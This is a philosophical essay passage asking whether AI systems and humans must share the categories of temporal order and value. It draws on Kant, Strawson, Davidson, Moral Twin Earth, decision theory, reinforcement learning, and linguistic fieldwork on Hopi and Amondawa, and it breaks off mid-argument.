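To follow the owner's instruction about the vase, the robot needs temporal order, the idea that some events come before others. It must also find out whether the guests have left yet, which requires tense, but it doesn't need a clock. Every learner has succession, meaning that one state follows another, but this is uninformative because everything that changes has it. Learners don't have to count hours, since many people don't. Temporal order is the most plausible candidate for something that all thinkers share.

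### Kant's house and ship

Kant discussed temporal order in the Second Analogy, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Its stated conclusion is that every event has a cause, but Kant reached it by asking how anyone can tell a change in the world from a change only in what they perceive. Cao's *A Defense of the Second Analogy* retells his two examples. Someone who looks at a house may see the roof first and then the basement. Someone who watches a ship go downstream sees it higher up the river and then lower down. One perception follows another in both cases, but only the ship has changed.

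1. A person's perceptions always come one after another, whether their objects exist together, like the parts of the house, or follow one another, like the positions of the ship.
2. The succession of perceptions therefore does not settle whether the person is looking at a lasting object or at an event.
3. The difference lies in what else the person could have perceived. The viewer could have looked at the basement first and the roof second, but nobody could have seen the ship lower down first on that voyage.
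4. Nothing in the two perceptions themselves reveals whether their order was optional. Nor can the person check them against time itself, because people perceive only things in time.
5. What fixes the order of the ship's positions must therefore be a rule that connects the change with an earlier state of the world, from which it had to follow.
6. To follow from an earlier state according to a rule is to have a cause. So every event that a person can experience has a cause, even if the person does not know what it is.

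The household robot has the same problem. If it turns its camera from the hall table to the front door, it records a vase and then a guest, though both were there all along. If it keeps the camera still while the vase falls, it records an intact vase and then fragments. To tell a change in its view from a change in the room, it needs some rule about how vases and guests behave, for example that a vase does not vanish when the camera turns away.

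### Strawson's charge and two replies

P. F. Strawson wrote in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) that Kant's argument proceeds by "a non sequitur of numbing grossness". Let A be the ship's position upstream and B its position downstream. Strawson accepted that if A comes before B, a person who perceives both must perceive A before B, provided both perceptions arrive with the same delay. (Thunder from five kilometres away takes about fifteen seconds to reach a listener, who may see a lamp come on before hearing a clap that happened first.) But this necessity is conceptual, because it follows from what it is to perceive a change. Kant concludes that earlier conditions made the change happen, which is a causal necessity. If a ship moved downstream for no reason, people on the bank would still see it upstream first. Strawson therefore accused Kant of shifting the word "necessary" from the order of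 the perceptions to the change itself, and of changing its meaning from conceptual to causal.

In *The Second Analogy*, Rosen (1997) replies that Strawson starts the argument in the wrong place. Strawson imagines someone who already perceives a series of events and wonders whether the series is objective. On Rosen's reading, Kant starts earlier, with what the senses supply before the mind has sorted it into objects and events. At that stage a thinker could not even seem to see a ship move. The thinker needs rules before anything can appear to happen, and Kant held that such rules amount to causal laws. Cao's defence is similar. It holds that Kant inferred causes from the need to give each event a definite place in time, not from the fixed order of perceptions. Nobody perceives a time attached to an event, so events have to fix one another's places.

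These replies answer the charge as Strawson put it, but they rely heavily on the claim that only causal rules can put events in order. Cao considers someone who turns on a light just before pushing a door. Both acts come before the door opens, so Cao has to explain why the push fixes the opening's place in time and turning on the light does not. Cao answers that causation is whatever rule orders our experience. Aliens who ordered events by a different rule would say that turning on the light had opened the door, and would not find this odd. Cao concedes that causation in this sense is weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word. It is also hard to see why the rules must have no exceptions. A robot could tell a falling vase from a moving camera if broken vases almost always stayed broken.

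Like Kant's argument for substance, this one starts from how people think. It assumes that we experience events as events, so it doesn't apply to a system that only registers one state after another. Rosen points to a passage in which Kant seems to allow for experience of this more limited kind. In Kant's example, the planets appear to the senses to move sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards, but nobody is wrong until they judge that the planets really move that way.

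Kant also thought that time belongs to the way people receive objects and not to things as they are in themselves. Brewer (2022), in *Kant on Time and Human Cognition*, connects this with the finite nature of human knowledge, which depends on objects it does not create. An infinite knower would not depend on objects this way, and its knowledge would not essentially be of a world in time. A neural network is finite by this test because its data come from elsewhere, but that does not settle whether time is a form of its experience, if it has any. In the second edition of the *Critique*, Kant wrote that all finite thinkers may have to share human space and time, though we cannot decide whether they do. Brewer explains that this is hard to decide because we know only our own kind of mind from within. We form the idea of another kind by subtracting something from ours, and the result may not be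 a possible mind. Scholars disagree about whether Kant thought his categories, such as cause, bind thinkers whose senses differ from ours.

### Learning from the results of action

A different argument applies directly to learned systems that act. An agent that learns from results does more of what worked before, so it has to match each result with the act that produced it. Because no act can produce what has already happened, the agent must treat results as later than the acts that produced them.

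Suppose that at nine o'clock the robot moves the vase away from the edge of the table. The owner praises it at five past, and at ten past it starts vacuuming. If the robot credited every act within five minutes of the praise, vacuuming would earn as much credit as saving the vase. In *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding it, programmers commonly avoid this mistake by scoring an act at step t only by the rewards that come after it:

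G_t = r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + γ²r_{t+3} + …

Each r is a reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The praise adds to the score for moving the vase but not to the score for vacuuming.

One may object that the programmer wrote this formula, so the temporal order is in the training procedure and not in the robot's representation of the world. The finished network might only turn each camera image into a movement. Its behavior would then be consistent with results following acts, even though it did not represent any event as earlier than another.

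The argument does better with a robot that plans. Suppose the vase stands on a tablecloth that needs washing. Lifting the vase and then pulling off the cloth is safe, but pulling off the cloth first breaks the vase. If a is the act of lifting, b the act of pulling and s the starting state, then

b(a(s)) ≠ a(b(s)).

A robot that works this out in advance must represent the same two acts in two different orders. An unordered list of the acts would not distinguish the two plans. While carrying out the plan, the robot must also keep track of which step it has reached, which is a rudimentary form of tense.

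Even this conclusion may be slightly too strong. Kant considered a lead ball that makes a hollow in the cushion it rests on. The ball and the hollow exist at the same time, so no time passes between cause and effect. As Cao reports it, Kant answered that the order of time matters, not the lapse of time. Putting the ball on a flat cushion produces a hollow, but a hollow already in the cushion does not produce a ball. Strictly, then, an agent needs an asymmetry between its actions and what depends on them. In a house, actions almost always come before what depends on them, so a robot that learned either this asymmetry or the order in time would have little reason to distinguish it from the other.

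### Systems that only predict

None of this applies to a system that never acts. A network that learns to label photographs in random order gains nothing from representing one photograph as earlier than another. A network that predicts a protein's shape receives a sequence, but that sequence gives the order of molecules along a chain, not an order in time.

Most language models relate words to one another through an operation that ignores word order, so developers usually add information about each word's position. But the order of words can differ from the order of the events they describe. "The guests left after the vase broke" mentions the leaving first, although it happened second. If the text continues "When the vase broke, the guests were still", a model can predict the next word better by using the order of events. Learning to predict text can therefore lead a model to represent temporal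 order even though it takes no actions. But the model would then have inherited that order from human data. If people had written only lists of things that exist at the same time, it would still have had word positions but no reason to learn about time.

Nor does prediction by itself give the sequence a direction. The probability of a string of words x₁, …, xₙ is the product of each word's probability given the words before it, and equally the product of each word's probability given the words after it:

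∏ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = ∏ P(xᵢ | xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ).

A perfect predictor would predict text equally well forwards or backwards. Vassilis Papadopoulos, Jérémie Wenger and Clément Hongler reported in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) that real models do slightly but consistently better forwards. The difference is in how easily networks learn each direction, and a backward model can still learn a great deal. An agent cannot treat the two directions as interchangeable, because it can influence only what comes later. After training language models to predict text, developers now commonly reward them for completing tasks, so this argument applies to those models too. Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out whether and how it represents time.

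### What relativity changes

The argument from action does not require an agent to put all events in a single order. That is fortunate, because according to Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) there is no such order. Suppose one observer finds that two events are a time Δt and a distance Δx apart. A second observer, who moves at speed v in the direction from the first event to the second, will find that the time between them is

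Δt′ = k(Δt − vΔx/c²),

where c is the speed of light and k is a positive number that depends on v. If Δt′ is negative, the second observer finds the events in the opposite order.

Suppose a vase broke on Earth at nine o'clock and a rock fell on Mars, twelve light-minutes away, at five past nine, both by Earth time. For an observer on Earth, the vase broke first. For an observer travelling from Earth towards Mars at half the speed of light, the bracket in the Lorentz transformation, (t − vx/c²), is 5 − 6 = −1 minute, so the rock fell first. Both observers are right, and they can disagree only because light from the breaking vase could not have reached Mars before the rock fell. When light could travel from one event to the other, all observers agree on which came first.

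Temporal order is therefore *partial*, meaning that for some pairs of events neither comes before the other. This refutes the idea that a correct picture of the world must place everything on one timeline with a single present moment. It does not affect the argument from action, because an act can influence only events that a signal no faster than light could reach, and the act comes before those events for every observer. The undefined cases hardly arise indoors, since light crosses a ten-metre room in about 33 billionths of a second.

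Engineers also sometimes use a partial order. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport considered computers that exchange messages but whose clocks disagree. He defined event A as happening before event B if both occur in the same computer and A comes first, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to B. All other pairs of events remain unordered. Programs can use this relation to coordinate their work without a shared clock or a complete timeline.

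### Hopi days

The most famous claim that some people lack our idea of time concerns speakers of Hopi, a language of north-eastern Arizona. In *An American Indian Model of the Universe*, published posthumously, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf (1950) wrote that Hopi has no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to time. In his account, the Hopi divide the world into what has become manifest and what is still becoming so. The manifest includes everything that the senses can reach or have reached, with no line between past and present. The rest includes the future, along with thoughts, wishes and hopes. Whorf compared this view to relativity because he thought both describe the world without the familiar contrast between time and space, though he considered the two quite different.

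Whorf's examples suggest a narrower claim than that the Hopi lack temporal order. In *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, Whorf (1941) observed that English speakers count days as they count men, although ten days cannot be present together as ten men can. They come to picture a length of time as a row of similar units, like bottles. According to Whorf, Hopi speakers say "They stayed until the eleventh day" rather than "They stayed ten days", and that the tenth day is later than the ninth rather than that ten days is more than nine. Whorf regarded this sense of things "becoming later" as the essence of time. He therefore held that the Hopi have no counted quantity of time but do have before and after, at least for what has already happened. In the later publication he denied that the unmanifest realm contains any comparable succession. That is difficult to reconcile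 with the careful planning of farming and building that he described in the same essay, since people who plan a harvest must expect to sow first.

The linguist Ekkehart Malotki spent four years studying how Hopi speakers talk about space and time, and in 1983 published a roughly 600-page rebuttal, *Hopi Time*. It opens with a Hopi sentence about someone waking a girl early the next day, at the hour when people pray to the sun. Malotki described words for the stages of dawn and dusk, compound words that count the days of a ceremony, and strings and sticks on which people marked each day with a knot or a notch. Some Hopi words can refer to either place or time, such as *ep*, "there" or "then". Malotki also argued that Hopi verbs have a future tense, marked by the ending *-ni*, and a single form for past and present.

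Bernard Comrie, an authority on tense, called the book's case against Whorf devastating but questioned this last point. The ending *-ni* also expresses wishes and commands, so it may mark what is not yet real rather than what is future, in which case Hopi would have no tenses. Among Whorf's defenders, John Lucy argued that Whorf had denied only that the Hopi have "what we call" time, not that they have any concept of it. Leanne Hinton objected that Malotki's translations sometimes add a reference to time that comes from English, as when a Hopi phrase for "three repetitions" becomes "three times". Her objection weakens some of the examples, but hardly the evidence of the knotted strings. The two sides still disagree about whether Hopi has tense and how its speakers think of duration, but the evidence from both indicates that Hopi speakers can place one event after another.

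### Amondawa seasons

Malotki believed that the Hopi, like everyone else, think of time by analogy with space. English speakers do this when they say that a holiday is approaching or they have put a bad year behind them. Sinha, Da Silva Sinha and colleagues (2014) challenged the assumption that all languages work this way. They studied Amondawa, the language of a small community in the Brazilian Amazon that had no sustained contact with outsiders until 1986. They observed daily life and gave speakers structured tasks. In one task, speakers laid out paper plates to represent the parts of the year. In others, the researchers elicited expressions for movement and location to check whether speakers also used them for time.

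Amondawa has many ways to describe motion and place, but its speakers did not extend them to relations between events. The language has number words only up to about four and no calendar of numbered months or years. Its speakers refer instead to the dry and rainy seasons, parts of the day, and the activities that go with them. They do not count their ages, but take new names as they pass from one stage of life to the next. Sinha and colleagues concluded that counted time depends on number systems and tools such as calendars, and that having such tools leads people to describe time in terms of space.

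Newspapers reported that the Amondawa had no idea of time, but Chris Sinha denied this, pointing out that they talk about events and sequences of events as everyone does. The linguist Pierre Pica raised a different objection in a 2011 BBC report. He argued that in small societies, words for places often refer to particular landmarks, such as a stretch of river that everybody knows, and are therefore hard to use for time. The speakers might still think of time in terms of space without their language showing it, and the study's linguistic tasks cannot rule this out. Nothing seems to prevent Amondawa speakers from learning the connection, though, since those who speak Portuguese use its spatial expressions for time without trouble. Later fieldwork on three other indigenous languages of Brazil also found hardly any spatial metaphors for time, and no single words for "past" and "future", though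 speakers could express both ideas in other ways.

Clock time and the habit of picturing time as a line or a length vary most among people. Many languages lack tense, but their speakers can still distinguish what has happened from what is to come. Temporal order recurs in every case that these researchers describe, including the Hopi and the Amondawa, the two that became famous as exceptions. But the Hopi and the Amondawa also plant, cook and raise children, and they have the same kind of brain as everyone else. Comparing languages therefore cannot show whether people share temporal order because they all act or because they all inherit it.

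## Value

A system can have the categories of object and temporal order without having the category of value. The owner wants the robot to protect the vase because a broken vase would be worse than a whole one. The robot could represent the vase as a lasting object, and its breaking as an event before or after the guests leave, without ranking either a whole vase or a broken one as better.

"Value" can mean three things. An *ordering* ranks outcomes by preference, so a system that has one would bring about some outcomes rather than others. *Evaluative concepts*, such as good and bad, are what a thinker uses to judge outcomes, acts and people. They leave room for error, since someone who prefers an outcome can still wonder whether it is better. *Particular values* are the things a thinker counts as good, such as honesty, fairness or an unbroken vase. Two people can both have the concept of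 good and disagree about whether fairness matters more than kindness.

### Preference without good and bad

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) sets out the conditions a preference ordering must meet to be measurable. The ordering covers gambles on outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. The usual modern version has four conditions.

1. *Completeness*: of any two options A and B, the system prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent.
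2. *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third option C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

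A system that meets these conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome x a number u(x), called its *utility*, and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility, Σ p(x)u(x).

Suppose the robot prefers a whole vase to a chipped one and a chipped one to a broken one. We can assign the whole vase a utility of 1 and the broken vase a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between a chipped vase for certain and a 70 per cent chance of a whole one with a 30 per cent chance of a broken one, the chipped vase has a utility of 0.7. The robot will then choose the chipped vase over a coin toss between whole and broken, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

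If we multiply each of these utilities by 10 and subtract 100, the three vases get −90, −93 and −100, and the robot makes exactly the same choices. The utilities therefore rank outcomes as better or worse than one another, with no fixed zero separating good from bad. If we instead reverse the sign of every utility, we get a robot that likes broken vases best and still satisfies all four conditions. Davidson (2004) observes in *Problems of Rationality* that theories of this kind restrict how preferences relate to one another but do not restrict any particular preference.

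A thermostat set to 20 degrees barely has a preference ordering. It turns the heating on whether the room is at 15 degrees or 10, and it never has to choose between them. Its behaviour is equally consistent with preferring 15 to 10 and with finding them equally bad. Davidson held more generally that an engineer may find ends represented in a machine's program without being entitled to interpret the machine as having those ends.

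The chess engine AlphaZero estimates the expected result of a position on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. A position with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the engine ranks this gamble above a certain draw. If a concept is an ability to sort new cases, the engine may have a concept of "better for White". But it cannot apply this concept to a vase or a promise, or compare the value of winning with the value of the electricity it uses, so the concept is far too narrow to be a category.

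The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent that maximises paperclips shows how an agent could rank its options without judging them good or bad. It ranks them by the expected number of paperclips. It can have a detailed picture of the world and plan years ahead, and it would smash a vase if that freed a shelf for paperclips. It might also learn what its owner means by "good", in order to predict and bargain with the owner. But it could apply the word correctly without being motivated by it, as a zoologist can identify leaves that are "edible for koalas" without wanting to eat them.

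An ordering is therefore the easiest of the three to attribute to a learned system. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought that any intelligence with limited resources would develop goals. But having goals doesn't entail having evaluative concepts, let alone valuing honesty.

### Davidson on interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson doubted that we can make sense of conceptual schemes radically different from our own. He argued that thinkers must share much more than the form of their preferences. His argument, in "Expressing Evaluations" and "The Objectivity of Values", starts with an imagined interpreter who meets a speaker and knows nothing about the speaker's language, beliefs or desires.

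1. Beliefs, desires and the meanings of words depend on one another. If a guest picks up the vase, we cannot tell what the guest wants without knowing what the guest believes, and we cannot learn either in any detail without understanding what the guest says.
2. The interpreter can find out that the speaker would prefer one sentence to be true rather than another before knowing what either sentence means.
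3. If these preferences form a rational pattern, the interpreter can work out from them how strongly the speaker believes and desires each sentence to be true.
4. To find out what the sentences are about, the interpreter has to look at their causes. If rain regularly causes the speaker to accept a sentence, the interpreter does best to take it to mean that it is raining.
5. The same applies to values. The interpreter can identify what the speaker wants only by assuming that the same things cause broadly similar wants in both of them.
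6. So an interpreter who succeeds will find that the speaker shares many of the interpreter's own basic values, and can make sense of differences only against this background.
7. A creature that nobody could interpret in this way would not have thoughts at all.

The third step may seem like magic, but the calculation is short. Davidson took it from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. Let d(S) be how much the speaker would welcome the news that S is true, and let p be the speaker's degree of belief in S. News that is certain in advance, such as "It will snow tomorrow or it won't", is worth nothing, so

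p·d(S) + (1 − p)·d(not S) = 0,

which gives

p = −d(not S) / (d(S) − d(not S)).

Davidson compared two sentences about the next day, one that no nuclear war breaks out and the other that the speaker finds a quarter in the street. Suppose both sentences have a desirability of 1. If the negation of the first has a desirability of −9,999, the speaker's degree of belief in the first is 9,999/10,000, or nearly certain. If the negation of the second has a desirability of only −0.01, the speaker's degree of belief in the second is about 1 per cent. The speaker would hardly mind not finding a quarter, having never expected to find one. The first equation also implies that a sentence and its negation cannot both be welcome news, and Davidson used this to identify the speaker's word for "not" from preferences alone.

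If Davidson was right, no learned system that thinks could have values wholly foreign to ours. This conclusion is much stronger than the claim that thinkers need an ordering. He added that when people understand one another fully and know all the relevant facts, we should expect them to agree on basic values.

The fifth step is the doubtful one. Rain causes people to believe that it is raining, but a farmer usually wants rain because it has not rained. The cause of a desire is often not the thing desired, so the method that works for beliefs does not directly apply to desires. It may not need to, because once the interpreter has learned from the speaker's beliefs which word means "paperclip", the interpreter can discover that the speaker wants paperclips above all else, without sharing that desire.

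In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer grants Davidson's whole account of interpretation and argues that it requires thinkers to share certain fairly formal values, such as avoiding contradictions and taking suitable means to their ends. An interpreter also needs some further agreement with the person being interpreted, but it doesn't have to include any particular substantive value. Lillehammer remarks that communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but this does little to help people who have to live with their disagreements. Davidson conceded that ideas of fairness and social welfare have no special role in working out what someone thinks.

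Intelligible goals may therefore be trivial or hostile. Elizabeth Anscombe discussed someone who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason, and a Nazi who wants to spend the last hour of life killing Jews. Some philosophers have thought such desires unintelligible. Lillehammer replies that Davidson's account can allow both if the rest of the person's attitudes are coherent and respond to the world roughly as ours do.

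The paperclip agent fits this description well. It wants its factory to stay dry, its records to be accurate and its electricity supply to continue. Any factory owner would understand these wants, and an interpreter could use them to learn the agent's language. The interpreter and the agent would disagree only about what the factory was ultimately for. Davidson could insist that such an agent has too little in common with us to count as a thinker, but it would still plan and make paperclips.

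Davidson took shared values to support the view that value judgments are objectively true or false. *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* argues that his reasoning falls short of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. The agreement itself is what matters for comparing different thinkers' categories, and Davidson's argument establishes it only for values that are close to conditions for being an agent at all.

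### The same "ought" for different acts

Even if a learned system had a word that worked like our "ought", it might apply the word to quite different acts. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons invented a story about such a difference, called Moral Twin Earth, to attack a theory of what moral words mean.

According to the theory, which they find in the work of Richard Boyd and David Brink, "good" gets its reference in the same way as "water". "Water" refers to H₂O because H₂O has shaped how people use the word. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a different liquid, XYZ, fills the lakes and the inhabitants call it "water". When they say "Water is not H₂O", they do not contradict us, because their word refers to XYZ. On Boyd's theory, "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property shapes how people use it.

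The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "ought" as we do, to decide what to do and to judge one another, but a different property shapes their use of the words. Suppose careful reflection would lead all humans to judge acts by their consequences, and all the twins to judge acts by duties such as keeping promises. If a guest has promised to look after a vase, and selling it would pay for a stranger's medicine, humans would say that the guest ought to sell it, and the twins would say that the guest ought not to.

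Most readers feel that the two groups disagree, but if "ought" worked like "water", they would just mean different things by it. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, make the same point with humans and Martians, who would learn each other's languages, translate each other's moral terms and argue about what to do. They call a theory of meaning *chauvinistic* if it ties a word so closely to one group's use of it that real disagreements disappear. They add that the problem also arises among humans. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether a government may spend money on welfare, and more reflection probably would not have led them to agree. On Boyd's theory, they might have been using different concepts.

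Philosophers have questioned the argument, which rests on an intuition about an imaginary case. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* notes that many consider the objection fatal to any theory it applies to, but defends Boyd's theory against it. Others accept that the two groups do not disagree and attribute the contrary intuition to details that readers overlook. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* rejects this response. The intuition seems to depend on how the twins use the word "ought". If it had no influence on what they did, praised or regretted, we would have little reason to translate it as our "ought". This suggests that a concept is evaluative mostly because of its role in guiding action, and that two thinkers can share the concept while applying it to different acts.

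Matti Eklund, who also argued that there could be alien languages, turned this possibility into a problem about our own concepts in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagined a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same *normative role* as ours, meaning that people use them in the same way to decide what to do, but don't apply to all the same things. If we write their "ought" as "ought*", the guest who keeps the promise does what the guest ought* to do but not what the guest ought to do. The two communities can differ in this way without anyone being mistaken about the facts.

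We may want to ask whose concept is the right one to live by, but the question is hard to pose. In our sense of "ought", we ought to use our concept, and in the other community's sense, they ought* to use theirs. If we ask a purely descriptive question instead, such as which concept makes a society more stable, we seem to have changed the subject. McPherson, in a review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, illustrates the symmetry with a character called Bad Guy. When you tell him that he ought not to have acted as he did, he replies, correctly, that he did what he ought* to have done, and he has a matching criticism of you for every criticism you make.

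It is easy to invent alternatives to "ought" that pose no such problem. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, defines "ought+" so that a person ought+ to do everything they ought to do, except help someone cross the street on a Thursday. This word describes a definite set of acts, but nobody has reason to worry about it. An alternative becomes a rival only if its meaning gives it the same role in decisions. Eklund contrasts this with a community of utilitarians who use a descriptive word for "maximises happiness" to guide their actions. The word has that role only because they believe that maximising happiness is right, and it would lose the role if they changed their minds.

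One response is to deny that such a community is possible. Perhaps the normative role of "ought" determines which acts a concept with that role picks out. If so, a system whose evaluative concepts had the same form as ours would have concepts that applied to the same things. According to McPherson, Eklund thinks this is the only defensible option for someone who believes that reality itself favours certain ways of acting, but he finds serious difficulties in it. Ordinary theories of reference imply that the other community is possible. McPherson also objects that Eklund describes normative role only in the abstract, which makes it hard to judge whether a role could determine which acts a concept picks out.

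Even if "ought" referred to the same acts for everyone, thinkers could still hold false beliefs about which acts those were. The guest who keeps the promise and the guest who sells the vase would have the same concept, and at least one of them would be wrong. A robot that shared the concept could make the same kind of mistake and break the vase.

### What people in thirty cultures rate as good

The psychologist Charles Osgood looked for the dimensions along which people's feelings about words vary. In his method, the *semantic differential*, people rate a word on scales between opposites. They might rate "thief" on seven-step scales from "nice" to "awful", "big" to "little" and "fast" to "slow". In American data, three dimensions accounted for much of the variation: *evaluation* (good or bad), *potency* (strong or weak) and *activity* (active or passive).

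To test whether these dimensions were peculiar to English, Osgood's group built new scales in each community, because translating the American scales could have imposed the American dimensions on the results. They started with 100 everyday nouns, such as "house", "bread", "thief" and "poison". About a hundred teenage boys in each community gave the first describing word that each noun brought to mind. The researchers selected about fifty of these words for being frequent, usable with many nouns and not too similar to one another. Local speakers supplied the opposites, and other boys rated the 100 nouns on the resulting scales.

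The researchers then looked for a few dimensions that would reproduce most of the ratings. If x is the average rating of noun n on scale s, the idea is that approximately

x(s, n) = a(s)·E(n) + b(s)·P(n) + c(s)·A(n),

where E, P and A are the noun's evaluation, potency and activity, and a, b and c measure how far the scale reflects each of them. For "nice–awful", a is large and the other two are small.

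In 1975, Osgood, William May and Murray Miron reported results from more than twenty communities. The project later grew to 30 cultures, and *Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014) reports that the same three dimensions appeared in all of them. Evaluation was usually the strongest.

When researchers analyse one community by itself, an evaluation dimension shows only that ratings on scales such as "nice–awful" and "sweet–sour" rise and fall together, whatever the boys liked. But Osgood's group also analysed the communities together, by comparing boys' ratings of the same 100 nouns on scales in different languages. Two evaluative scales can match only if both groups of boys rate largely the same nouns as good. If one community had loved poison and hated bread, its scales would have run in the opposite direction. The joint analysis is therefore evidence of some shared content as well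 as shared form.

The evidence is limited because literate schoolboys are a narrow sample of any culture, and because asking for opposites encourages answers that fall on a line between two poles. The ratings also measure feelings about words, so general liking or disliking could produce an evaluation dimension even in someone who never asked whether those reactions were correct. Boys who agree that bread is good and poison is bad may also disagree about how bread should be distributed.

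### Words for good and bad

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that every language has words for about 65 basic meanings that no one can define in simpler terms, including "good" and "bad". Defining "good" as "desirable", for example, is circular, because "desirable" means "worth wanting" and "worth" has to be explained in terms of "good". Wierzbicka and her colleagues, above all Cliff Goddard, have looked for words with these meanings in languages from many families. The word for "good" may be a verb rather than an adjective, or it may have other meanings as well.

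Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson attacked claims of this kind in *The Myth of Language Universals* (2009). They pointed out that linguists have good descriptions of fewer than a tenth of the world's several thousand languages. They argued that many supposed universals are either strong tendencies with exceptions or claims stated so abstractly that no language could contradict them. Some languages, for instance, have no everyday words for "left" and "right" as English speakers use them to locate things, though these concepts might seem basic.

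This criticism weakens the inference from the languages Wierzbicka's group has studied to all languages. It is less of a problem for the claim about "good" and "bad", since Evans and Levinson's strongest examples concern grammar, sounds and space. The allowance for words with several meanings is more worrying. If a word covers "good", "beautiful" and "healthy", the linguist has to decide whether "good" is one of its separate meanings or only the nearest English translation. Observers can also miss concepts that speakers do have. Davidson repeats Bruce Chatwin's account of Thomas Bridges, a missionary in Patagonia in the 1880s. Outsiders had taken a lack of abstract moral words for a lack of moral ideas, but Bridges found a complex language with an unexpectedly large vocabulary where Darwin had heard little more than grunts.

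Wierzbicka does not think particular values are universal. She has argued that "fair", in the sense of "That's not fair", expresses an idea characteristic of English speakers and has no exact equivalent in most other European languages. German borrowed the English word. Speakers of a language without such a word can still object when someone takes too large a share, but they may group that complaint with injustice, greed or bad manners.

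Emotion words show a similar mixture. *The Meaning of Emotion*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes a study that used a database of 2,474 languages from 20 major families. The researchers looked for words that name two emotions, such as a Persian word that can mean either grief or regret, and took each pairing as a sign that speakers see the two emotions as similar. The pairings varied widely between language families, but in every family pleasant emotions tended to be paired with other pleasant ones, and unpleasant emotions with other unpleasant ones.

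People everywhere seem to sort things into better and worse, and their languages apparently have words for doing so. This form of value recurs among people about as reliably as anything psychologists and linguists have looked for. The content, meaning which things people rank as better or worse, recurs only in part. Communities agree most about things that help or harm nearly everyone, such as bread and poison, and less about how to define fairness or when someone should break a promise to help a stranger. Much of the agreement probably exists because people's bodies need the same food and their children need the same care. A battery-powered robot could rank outcomes just as consistently without having any reason of its own to prefer bread to poison.

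## Whether any set of categories can be shown to be the only one

Kant's and Strawson's arguments start from how people think, and the studies of infants and languages compare people only with one another. Even if all of this work succeeds, it shows at most that humans need the categories of object, property, temporal order and value. A *uniqueness proof* would have to show that no thinker of any kind could use a different set. Philosophers have disputed since the 1960s whether such a proof is possible, and they still disagree about whether Kant thought he had one.

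### What Kant left open

Kant held that human knowledge needs two capacities. People receive data from objects through *sensibility* and think about those objects with concepts through *understanding*. The fixed form of human sensibility is space and time, and that of human understanding is the twelve categories, including substance and cause. Kant admitted that we cannot decide whether all finite thinkers share space and time, but he made no equally plain admission about the categories.

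In *On the Necessity of the Categories*, Gomes, Moore and Stephenson distinguish three positions Kant might have held about thinkers who depend on outside data, as we do, but have different categories.

- *Contingency*: we can know that such thinkers are possible.
- *Necessity*: we can know that they are impossible.
- *Undecidability*: we cannot know either.

They soon set Contingency aside. If we cannot know whether a thinker could have a sensibility unlike ours, it would be odd if we could know that a thinker could have an understanding unlike ours.

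It is unclear from Kant's text which of the other two views he held. In one passage he wrote that we can give no further reason why our understanding uses just these categories, any more than why we perceive in space and time. This sounds like Undecidability, as if the categories were a brute fact about humans, but he might have meant a brute fact about every thinker that depends on outside data. Elsewhere he wrote that the categories extend to objects of any sensibility, whether or not it resembles ours. This sounds like Necessity, but it may mean only that we could apply our categories to all such objects. Other thinkers might think about the same objects differently, as one person finds a house by street names and another by compass bearings.

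Kant's wider system does not settle the matter either. A defender of Necessity has to explain how anyone could know it. Perhaps the categories follow by definition from the idea of a thinker that judges. If every judgment applies a predicate to a subject, then the predicate applies to all, some or none of the things the subject covers, which accounts for those forms of judgment. But Kant's table contains much more, and Eklund doubts that every thought has a subject and a predicate. If the categories do not follow by definition, Kant needs another account of how we know that all thinkers share them. His usual account relies on space and time, which may be peculiar to us.

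Undecidability has a matching difficulty. Kant was sure that every thinker of this kind must unite its representations in a single consciousness. If reflecting on our own minds can establish this about all of them, a defender of Undecidability has to explain why it cannot also establish their categories.

Perhaps Kant thought we cannot know which of the two positions is true. Gomes and colleagues show that this would contradict his view that philosophy is a kind of self-knowledge in which nothing has to stay hidden.

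1. Suppose that whenever we can know something in philosophy, we can also know that we can know it.
2. Suppose too that we cannot know whether Necessity or Undecidability is true.
3. If Necessity were true, we could know that other categories are impossible. By the supposition about self-knowledge, we could then know that Necessity is true.
4. We cannot know that, so Necessity is false and Undecidability is true.
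5. But anyone who knew both suppositions could reason this way and so come to know that Undecidability is true, which contradicts the claim that we cannot know which position is true.

Both suppositions may be true, but nobody can know them both. Kant could have suspected that the matter was beyond our knowledge, but he was not entitled to assert it, which may be why he kept silent.

Kant also recognised *practical* grounds for accepting a claim, which come from what we are obliged to do and not from evidence alone. He thought we accept our own freedom on such grounds. Gomes and Stephenson draw an argument of this kind from Kant's ethics in *On the Practical Necessity of the Categories* (accepted by *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in November 2025).

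1. Every finite rational thinker is subject to the moral law.
2. Any thinker subject to the moral law is free.
3. Any finite thinker that is free has the concept of freedom.
4. Freedom is a kind of causing, so a thinker with the concept of freedom has the concept of cause.
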